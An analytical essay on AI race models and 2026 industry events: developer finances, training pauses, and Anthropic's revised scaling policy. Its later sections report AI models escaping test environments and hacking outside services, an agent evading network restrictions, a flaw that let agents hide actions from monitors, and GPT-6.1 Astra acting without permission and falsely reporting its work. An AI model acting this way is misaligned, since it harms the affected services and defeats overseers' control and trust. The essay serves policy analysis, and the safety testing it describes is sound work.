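Fudenberg and Koh describe a strategy in which the leader uses its lead to wait for safety to catch up. The leader races until it is a chosen distance above the safety threshold, which may be its current distance, and then pauses until either the threshold or its rival reaches it. If the threshold reaches it first, the leader advances at the same speed as the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. If the rival catches up first, both firms pause until the threshold reaches them.

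A leader that is too far above the threshold never pauses, because waiting for safety would mean a long period of danger and lost growth. Two tied firms also race if they are too far above it. A lead may therefore not make a firm any more careful if safety has been badly neglected.

### Whether a leader wants to pause

A three-month lead lets a firm pause, but its owners still have to gain from the pause. In the model, a firm's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 15%. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 5% a year. If both slow to half speed, that growth falls by 2.5 percentage points, to about 2.5%. If only one slows to half speed, its growth falls by 10 points, so its profits shrink by about 5% a year.

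Assume for now that the risk of disaster is the same at every point above the threshold. If that risk is below 2.5% a year, two firms that start level with safety won't keep pacing, because either one can do better by racing. If it is above 10%, racing forever isn't an equilibrium, because the leader gains by spending some time at the threshold even against a rival that never slows down. Avoiding the risk is worth more to the leader than the growth it loses.

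Between 2.5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The general formulas for the two cutoffs are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

where α is the growth a firm gets from its own racing and β is the growth it loses when its rival races. If the risk rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh compare these cutoffs with the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable.

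In one example from the middle region, the leader is exactly at the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader slows down and both firms stay safe permanently. If the rival would race forever, the leader gains only a short period of safety by slowing down, and it loses its lead. Its payoff is then 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing immediately, so it races.

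The threat of a future race can also help the firms hold back now. Each firm can promise to pace as long as the other does, and to race forever if the other ever stops. This works if the threat is credible and both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. But the threat is useful only if neither firm has to carry it out, and a firm that misreads its rival's progress might start the race by mistake.

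Neither cutoff depends on the size of the lead. A lead gives a firm time to hold back, but the danger to its own profits determines whether permanent pacing is worthwhile. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that a developer will become careful simply because it is far ahead.

The cutoffs also leave out harm to outsiders. Suppose the yearly risk of a disaster is 20%, but only one disaster in ten would end the firms' profits. The yearly risk to their profits is then 2%, so they race. If every disaster would end their profits, they would have good reason to pace. Managers who also cared about outsiders would be willing to pace at a lower risk to their own profits.

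Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with safety. If safety moved at 80% of racing speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 2.5% and 10% to 1% and 4%. Patience also helps when the risk rises with distance, since more patient firms give more weight to dangers later in the race.

### Progress that rivals can't see

A firm can't respond to progress it doesn't know about. If a developer keeps a new system to itself for six months before releasing it, it could go from half speed to full speed and gain three months on its rival before the rival noticed. The developer would then keep its lead even if the rival immediately started racing.

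Fudenberg and Koh found that this matters most when the risk is in the middle region, where pacing works only if the delay before release is short enough. Pacing can survive any delay if the risk is above that region, and even immediate release doesn't help if the risk is below it. Their formula gives a maximum delay of about eleven months for the same illustrative profits, a constant risk of 3% a year and firms that discount future profits at 10% a year. At a risk of 5%, the maximum is 4.7 years. The exact times depend on invented numbers, but they show how a higher shared risk can make up for less information.

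This seems to contradict the finding that information makes races more dangerous, but the two models involve different uses of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much safety they give up. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other later, so a firm has less to gain from speeding up if it expects its rival to notice. Openness is therefore more useful when competitors have some arrangement to protect, even an informal one.

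Secrecy also makes a lead harder to use. Suppose a company's unreleased system is three months ahead of its rival's latest product. If the rival has an unreleased system two months ahead of that product, the true lead is one month. A careful company that doesn't know about the rival's unreleased system might pause for too long or, if it estimates its lead cautiously, not pause at all.

### Do people in front behave more safely?

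In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people compete in a simple online race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, or the players split it if they tied.

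Unsafe also paid slightly more in each round, but the more often a player chose it, the more likely she was to lose all her earnings from the race if she won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a player who chose Unsafe half the time and then won or tied had a 30% chance of losing everything.

A one-step lead is slack in much the same way as in the models. The player in front can choose Safe for two rounds while her rival chooses Unsafe, and they will then be level. But she doesn't know when the race will end, so she can't be sure her lead will last until then.

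The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no clear link. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often, about 64% of the time.

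They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the simpler analyses, an opponent's Unsafe choice more than doubled the odds.

The evidence about leads is much weaker than the title of *Falling Behind* suggests. In one analysis, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That result was just significant (p = 0.048), and the p-value rose to 0.113 when Fernández Domingos and Han left out the player's first choice of the race. In two simpler analyses that didn't let the effect of a lead depend on earlier choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

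The estimate also changed direction after a player's own Unsafe choice. If she had chosen Unsafe in the previous round and her opponent had chosen Safe, each step of lead went with about 19% higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. Some players may have treated a lead as a chance to be careful, while others may have repeated the choice that had put them ahead. Since choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead, the experiment can't easily separate the effect of a lead from the habits of the players who gain one.

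A better test would randomly give some players a head start and compare their choices with those of players who started even. It would also make an accident harm both players. In this experiment, only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player in second place had no reason to fear her opponent's carelessness, and an accident couldn't harm anyone outside the race.

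## Richer developers, or fewer of them, in a race

A company that receives more money during a race can hire safety researchers, or it can buy more chips and go faster. Its rivals may well receive more money at the same time, as happens when investors get excited about a whole industry. Economists have therefore modelled how extra resources affect a race and how much the effect depends on the number of competitors who share them.

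### When extra resources go to safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and disaster becomes more likely.

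Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on how many firms there are. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them, but above that number they race even though its expected value to them is negative. The effect of resources on risk changes direction at the same number. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, so they presumably increase the risk when there are many.

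A simplified example shows why this might happen. It is not their model, but it has a similar cutoff. Suppose each firm spends a share *a* of its resources on speed, and its AGI causes a disaster with probability *a*. Winning safely has a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every firm a payoff of −1, whoever causes it. Firms discount the future at 10% a year. A poor firm that spent everything on speed would finish in ten years on average, and a rich one in one year.

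If a firm chooses a′ while its N − 1 rivals choose a, its expected payoff is

[a′(1 − 2a′) − (N − 1)a²] / [d + a′ + (N − 1)a]

where d is the discount rate divided by the firm's resources, so it is 1 for poor firms and 0.1 for rich ones. When no firm can do better by changing its choice,

d(1 − 4a) + (N − 1)a − (3N − 1)a² = 0

| Number of firms | Chance of disaster if firms are poor | Chance of disaster if firms are rich | Average payoff to each poor firm when someone finishes |
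|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 28% | −0.12 |

With two firms, each benefits on average when the race ends, so they hurry partly to get that benefit sooner. Wealth cuts the average wait from 21 years to about two. With less time to wait, they have less reason to hurry, and they spend a larger share on safety.

With five firms, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning but suffers from a disaster whoever causes it. The end of the race is now bad for them on average, so each has some reason to slow down to postpone it. But if they are all rich, one of them will probably finish within a year anyway. One firm's restraint then delays the end very little, so they all spend slightly more on speed.

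A firm in the crowded race can't avoid an expected loss by quitting. In the example, a poor firm racing against four others has an expected discounted loss of 0.07. If it drops out, its expected loss rises to 0.14, because the other four can still cause a disaster and the firm can no longer win. Dziuda gives the same reason why firms would keep racing towards an outcome they expect to be bad for them.

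The differences in the table are small, and different invented numbers would move the cutoff. But the example shows that the same amount of money can have opposite effects on equally selfish firms.

### Dearer chips and subsidies

Governments could also change how much computing power a developer's money buys. McKay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager studied this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), using numerical examples in which competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. When the competitors are alike, a higher price for computing power makes the race safer only if performance grows faster with computing power than safety does.

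Suppose four times as much computing power makes a system four times as capable but only doubles the useful safety work. If the price of computing power rises fourfold and a developer keeps its budget and priorities the same, its system will be a quarter as capable and it will do half as much safety work, which is twice as much for each unit of capability. If safety work depended more heavily on computing power than capability did, the same price rise would reduce the safety work done for each unit of capability.

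They also found that a large enough subsidy to one competitor could make the chance of disaster as low as the government liked, probably because the recipient gets so far ahead that it can spend heavily on safety without losing. A subsidy to every competitor gives none of them such a lead. It works more like a fall in the price of chips, and may only fund a faster race.

One difficulty with subsidizing a single developer is that the government has to choose the right one. When the competitors differed in productivity, supporting the more productive one was often safer. The recipient must also want to prevent a disaster, or it may just use the subsidy to increase its lead.

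### The prize and the externality

A developer may race because it wants to beat its rivals or because others bear much of the danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these two motives.

In this model, each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. More capable systems are more dangerous, but safety knowledge accumulates and makes all later systems safer. Slowing down gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to each dangerous system.

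A disaster at any developer destroys the future value of all of them. Otherwise, each developer keeps a valuable business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. The prize usually goes to an early finisher. If one of three developers finishes a year before the other two, and those two finish at the same time, the first has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

Suppose delaying all three developers by a month would reduce the hazard by V. Hazard is the danger added up over the whole race, and when it is small, it nearly equals the chance of disaster. If a common rule imposes the delay, no developer's chance of winning the prize changes. The only downside is the month's wait, which Gan sets at 0.25%, so the delay is worthwhile if V is at least 0.25%.

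A developer that slows down alone also reduces its chance of winning the prize, which costs it another 2.5%. It prevents only a third of the hazard, because the other two developers account for the rest. It will therefore accept the delay only if a third of V is at least 2.75%, which makes the required V about 8.3%. In general, the developer requires

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. With no reward for arriving early, κ is 0 and the required V falls to 0.75%.

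| Situation with three developers | Computing power spent on capability | Length of race | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

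The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The last row matters because governments may not tolerate a delay of more than four years. A rule that delays the end of the race by only one year still leaves nearly an even chance of disaster.

A common rule lowers the chance of disaster by 69 percentage points. We can divide this reduction between two causes, the contest for first place and each developer's failure to count all the hazard it adds. Removing the contest first lowers the chance by 63 points. If we first make each developer count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls by 42 points, and removing the contest accounts for the remaining 27. The order matters because the two causes strengthen each other, since a developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard needs a much smaller reason to speed up. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains about 65% of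 the reduction.

The common rule here is the one that would earn the developers the most money in total. It doesn't account for other people's lives and property, so even 69 months might be too fast for everyone else.

### More developers, and shared discoveries

In Gan's model, a race with more developers is faster and more dangerous. Two developers devote 11% of their computing power to capability and finish in about 28 months, with a 53% chance of disaster. Four or five devote 95%, the most the model allows, and finish in under 15 months, with an 81% chance of disaster. Each extra developer gives the others another rival whose chance of winning they can take, and reduces the share of the danger that each developer takes into account.

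These figures assume that extra developers make the industry more dangerous only if someone speeds up. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, a developer may choose to slow down when another joins. Even so, the total risk rose in every case Gan calculated as the number of developers went from one to five.

Open source could remove the pressure without reducing the number of developers. If every developer publishes each discovery about capability immediately, none can get ahead, so the prize gives nobody a reason to hurry. One developer's research also speeds up the whole industry by a third as much as the same research by all three would, and adds a third as much danger. Each developer therefore weighs speed against danger in the same proportion as under a common rule, and all three choose to slow to the same 69-month pace.

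Publication would work less well in practice than in Gan's model. If discoveries come out six months late, the discoverer keeps a six-month head start, and companies would have good reason to keep their best ideas private. Foreign rivals could also use the published work. The disaster in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, so the model also leaves out criminals who might use the discoveries to build weapons.

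Another model, in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), gives some reason to doubt that similar technology makes competitors more patient. In it, a race to deploy too early becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike. Open source would presumably make them more alike, though in its ideal form it also removes the advantage of going first. The model also shows an opposite risk, that too few firms enter the market because they may wait for their rivals to test a new technology.

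### When one developer slows down

Suppose one of Gan's three developers cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, 0.06%. If its rivals carried on as before, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to about 61%, because the careful developer would have removed nearly all of its own third of the hazard. In fact its rivals slow down a little, from 50% to 35%, which brings the chance to 57%. The total reduction of 18 percentage points is about 27% of the reduction when the common rule binds all three.

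The rivals respond weakly because they still want the prize and still ignore most of the danger they create. Some might even speed up. In Gan's model, a small amount of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the business each developer keeps anyway, and speed up if the prize is comparatively small. With three developers, the response changes direction when the prize is worth three times that business.

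Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach sometimes gains from doing so, because its competitors should slow down too. Competitors have much less reason to slow down if they think the firm will soon start racing again.

Even if every developer spends more on safety, a faster race may offset some of the benefit. When Gan raises the required safety share from 5% to 25%, developers increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all that remains. The chance of disaster falls only to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits capability research. The White House Accord of September 2026 asks companies for safety controls but doesn't limit their speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

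The same thing happens when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of research yielded 25% more knowledge and developers kept to their old speed, the chance of disaster would fall to 63%. But they speed up because each extra month of delay now protects them less, so the chance falls only to 66%.

What the developer gives up for safety also matters. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) studied one developer that can take computing power for safety from its customers or from capability research. In the baseline, taking it from customers early in the period lowered the chance of disaster from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. That result was within one percentage point of the result from the best rule tested that also cut capability research. The computing power that serves customers is therefore a kind of recoverable slack, though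 a developer in a race may be unwilling to use it if customers can switch to a rival.

### Where the 18 months comes from

The 18 months in Gan's comparison is an assumption taken, like the 75% chance of disaster at full speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability, then adjusts the importance of a head start until they choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce this pace if the other assumptions were right, and how much a common rule would then slow development. It can't show that competition actually makes AI development this fast.

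| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of race at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project scenario |
| Chance of disaster at full speed | 75%, with 25% as a lower case | AI Futures Project scenario for the higher figure |
| Chance of disaster after a 12-month pause for safety work | 40% | Adapted from the same scenario |
| Number of developers | 3 | AI Futures Project scenario |
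| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Prize as a share of the industry's value | 50% | Assumed |
| Improvement in odds from a one-year head start | 2.5 times | Adjusted to produce the assumed speed |

Computing power also keeps doubling however slowly the developers go, and would grow nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months. Investors seem unlikely to pay for so many chips while capabilities barely improved for years. If they didn't pay for them, the same cut in research would delay the end of the race much longer, and the developers would choose a different pace.

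The model can't reproduce the assumed race if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months. The danger is then concentrated in so short a time that going faster greatly reduces exposure to it, and a developer would rather nearly stop or go as fast as possible than choose a speed in between. If the strength of the contest is instead kept at its original value, developers race as fast as they can.

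It also fails if the full-speed chance of disaster is below about 12%. Impatience and the externality alone would then push developers past the assumed speed, even without a contest for first place. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger at 5% to 10%, but those estimates don't assume a race at full speed, so they should be lower than the model's figure. If the full-speed chance is 25%, the contest explains less than half of the difference between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders.

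### What kind of wealth helps

More competitors generally make a race more dangerous in these models, but the models differ on whether a new competitor adds resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, which is like breaking up a large company. In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power, as a start-up does when it brings in new investors. Merging three developers into two might therefore reduce the risk by less than Gan's figures for two and three developers suggest, because the two remaining companies would still have all the chips.

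They disagree more about wealth, mainly because wealth has a different effect in each model. In the study by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, it buys computing power, so the result depends on how well computing power produces safety. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, it brings the end of the race closer, which makes firms more careful only if they expect to gain from what happens then. Before giving money to every developer, I would most want to check whether they do expect to gain.

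Gan's model suggests that the most useful wealth is a business that doesn't depend on winning the race. In the starting case, the prize is worth three times the business that each developer keeps if it loses. Developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If the prize is worth only as much as that business, those figures fall to about 8% and 49%. If it is worth nine times as much, developers race as fast as they can. Only the ratio matters, so a boom that doubles the value of both the prize and the business doesn't change developers' choices or the chance of disaster.

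Such a business gives the developer something to lose, as franchise value does for a bank, and it also reduces what the developer gains by winning the race. A developer with the same cash but no other source of income might see winning as its only chance to survive. The business makes managers careful only if they believe their own actions affect the chance of a disaster.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion on that point. In its model, the risk appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out when each decides when to deploy, so even the prospect of an enormous disaster deters nobody. In Gan's model, the danger slows developers down because each can make a disaster less likely by going slower. Managers who think somebody else will cause the disaster anyway would behave more like the competitors in the more pessimistic model.

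### The dangers of having few developers

If competition makes the race dangerous, a government might restrict who can take part. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capability. The model also provides a case for some public projects that put safety before speed. Such a project adds a competitor but may encourage private firms to be more cautious.

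But with fewer developers, each would hold more power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but very bad outcome in which AI as capable as people concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. None of the race models counts this as a disaster, so a policy that lowers the chance of losing control of AI could look safe in all of them while making it easier for one company to dominate everyone else.

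The supported developers might also waste their slack, as the iron ore mines around the Great Lakes did. Spending it on higher pay or unrelated products would do little for safety. The protection may not last long, since the prospect of high profits gives investors a reason to back new competitors in countries that don't apply the limit.

Companies already in the race would have a strong interest in how a government wrote the rules. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, applies George Stigler's theory of regulation to a proposal to let leading AI developers agree on limits to their progress. Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want and benefit from it. On this view, an exemption from competition law could help the leaders keep newcomers out in the name of safety.

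Bueno de Mesquita gives a different explanation for why companies ask for rules. A developer may sincerely want everyone to slow down but be unable to risk doing it alone. Both explanations could be true of the same company, so we can learn more from the details of the rule than from the request. A cap on capability research deprives the leaders of something they want. A licence that costs $50 million hardly affects a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it could stop a start-up from entering at all, and the leaders could keep racing one another as fast as before.

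## What AI developers did with money and a lead

In a formal model, the assumptions determine what a developer does with more money or a longer lead. The companies building the most advanced AI had plenty of money in 2025 and 2026 but were seldom far ahead of one another. In the second half of 2026, several of them stopped or delayed work because they thought it was unsafe.

### Large incomes and larger promises

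Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts on 26 October 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and then to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The net loss for that half-year was $80.7 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge that reflected the rise in Anthropic's value. The operating loss was $693 million. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported that the company made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter.

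Anthropic has already promised much of this income to its suppliers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay its three main cloud suppliers at least $44.9 billion (Microsoft), $110 billion (Amazon) and $114.5 billion (Google). It owes most of this whether or not it uses the computers. Spread evenly over seven to ten years, the total is $27 billion to $38 billion a year. If revenue stayed at its second-quarter level, about $46 billion a year, these payments would take 58% to 83% of it. Around 80% of the revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, so many of them could spend less next month.

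Each of these contracts raises the minimum Anthropic needs to survive, so it has much less slack than its revenue suggests. It could probably pay for almost any safety test, but it might not survive several years without growth.

Investors can cover a funding gap for a while. Before the sale, Hindustan Times reported that it might raise as much as $100 billion. Such funding is potential slack, which depends on investors' confidence. Some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

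Outsiders know less about OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and has put off its own listing until 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that he expected the company to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion, and that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those commitments average $175 billion a year, nearly nine times the revenue he expected. Both companies were therefore rich by ordinary standards but were counting on becoming much richer.

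### Leads of a few months

Leads were short throughout this period. Google released Gemini 3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within little more than three weeks in late 2025, and each model did best on some tests. By June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting". That lead came mostly from winning business customers early, so it did not necessarily mean that Anthropic had better technology.

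Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). These are one competitor's estimates, and he can't see all of his rivals' unreleased work.

OpenAI was rich but feared losing its lead after Google released Gemini 3. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put off advertising and other projects and work on improving ChatGPT instead. GPT-5.2 came out less than two weeks later. OpenAI had slack in the form of projects that could wait, and it used that slack to try to catch up. Fear of falling behind was enough to change its priorities within days, though this doesn't show that it tested the new model less carefully.

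### The delays of 2026

Eight months later, on 7 August, OpenAI delayed a model called Astra because of its hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first such decision by a leading developer. There were at least five other delays and pauses from August through November.

| Announced | What the developer did | Trigger | Length |
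|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release | Signs that Astra could break into well-defended systems | Several weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI paused some training of models meant for release | Its models had attacked another company in July | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run |
| 31 August | Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Its models had entered outside systems during tests | Several weeks |
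| 25 September | OpenAI stopped training and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in its own safety tests | No new date given |
| 30 November | Anthropic postponed training its next model | None, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

In the July attack, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models meant for release. It continued smaller training runs and work on products for customers.

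OpenAI said it paused because more capable models are more dangerous to train and test, even inside the company, so it needed better isolation and monitoring before it went on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that this work caused "great cost and delays" but gives no sum. It estimates that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run. The two-week pause was only about 4% of a year, so the monitoring could easily end up costing more than the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest planned run started on 28 August.

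It is unclear how much the delay improved safety. In a test modelled on the July attack, OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. The extra weeks of work may not explain this difference, because the two models differ in many other ways. In a different simulation, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

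The first pause had left serious gaps. On 20 September, an AI agent that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. A month earlier, OpenAI had set a much stricter standard for its most serious alerts, under which staff should pause an activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

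OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its own systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. This fits Raemon's conjecture that spare time helps people notice dangers, although here staff were deliberately looking for them. OpenAI might have been able to run the same search without pausing, but an escape would then have been more dangerous.

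Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but neither had verified the fixes.

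### A model that nobody got to buy

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done. It also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations (The Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

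Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI some sales, but fewer than it might seem, because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, which had only just come out. OpenAI also plans to keep improving the shelved model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A business that lets an agent manage its files will soon notice if the agent ignores instructions and lies about the results. Part of the danger would therefore have fallen on OpenAI's own customers, so even a company that cared only about profit might have held the model back.

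### Anthropic and Meta hold back too

Anthropic's August suspension followed incidents similar to OpenAI's but smaller in scale. A testing partner had mistakenly left internet access on, and four of Anthropic's models entered real systems without permission during exercises lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic blamed the faulty set-up and said its models had not deliberately evaded oversight.

The November delay is more interesting because, by Amodei's account, no incident or credible worry about one prompted it. Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. It wanted better protection against theft of the model and stronger evidence that the model would behave as intended. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that build and run models,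 and was now moving more than a hundred others.

Anthropic had already disclosed in its October filing that it delayed the pre-training of a new model by more than a month, also to protect it against theft. This may be the same delay, so the table counts it once. If it is, Anthropic made the decision before it had the money from selling shares, though it could have been counting on that money.

The main drawback of the pause is that Anthropic's next model will arrive later. Existing versions of Claude stayed on sale, and Anthropic could use some of the idle chips to serve customers or run safety experiments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. If Anthropic was three months ahead of a rival, a six-week pause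 would use up half its lead.

Meta gave a similar reason for holding back its Muse model. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay in September 2026 when he suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. A developer can thus use its own caution to argue that a common rule is unnecessary.

Anthropic's filing also suggests that money could pay for care more directly, by letting a company enforce its rules more strictly and lose the revenue. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who later turned out to be breaking its rules, and it keeps earning from such customers while it investigates them. If the share was the same in the first half of the year, these customers brought in $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, more than the whole operating loss. Some of them had broken only commercial terms and were not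 dangerous. But stricter enforcement would worry a company with secure profits much less than one that is barely breaking even.

### A promise to wait while ahead

In February 2026, months before any of these pauses, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the voluntary policy that governs when it delays training or releasing models. Under earlier versions, Anthropic committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0, Anthropic's clearest commitment to delay applies only while it is in the lead.

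That commitment has two conditions. Anthropic must have, or be about to have, a "highly capable" model, which provisionally meant one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy doesn't specify how many months make a lead significant.

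A second commitment covers competitors that are close but careful. Together the two leave a gap:

| Anthropic's competitors | What it promises once it has a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue that the risk is contained, or until it has lost its lead |
| Some are close, and strong evidence shows that all of them are careful | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
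| Some are close, and at least one is careless or hard to judge | No promise to delay |

The first row is close to Fudenberg and Koh's strategy of pausing until safety or a rival catches up, but in their model both firms then keep pausing. The third row seems the most likely in practice, because the leading developers are often only months apart and struggle to judge one another's precautions.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger depends on every developer. If it stopped while others carried on, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It repeated this argument in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), but added that the situation had not yet arisen. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* discusses a second justification. Under the old policy, admitting that a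 model had crossed a danger threshold could lead to very costly precautions or a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had taken the old version as a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers made no similar ones. A critic replied in the LessWrong discussion that the old text clearly read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change.

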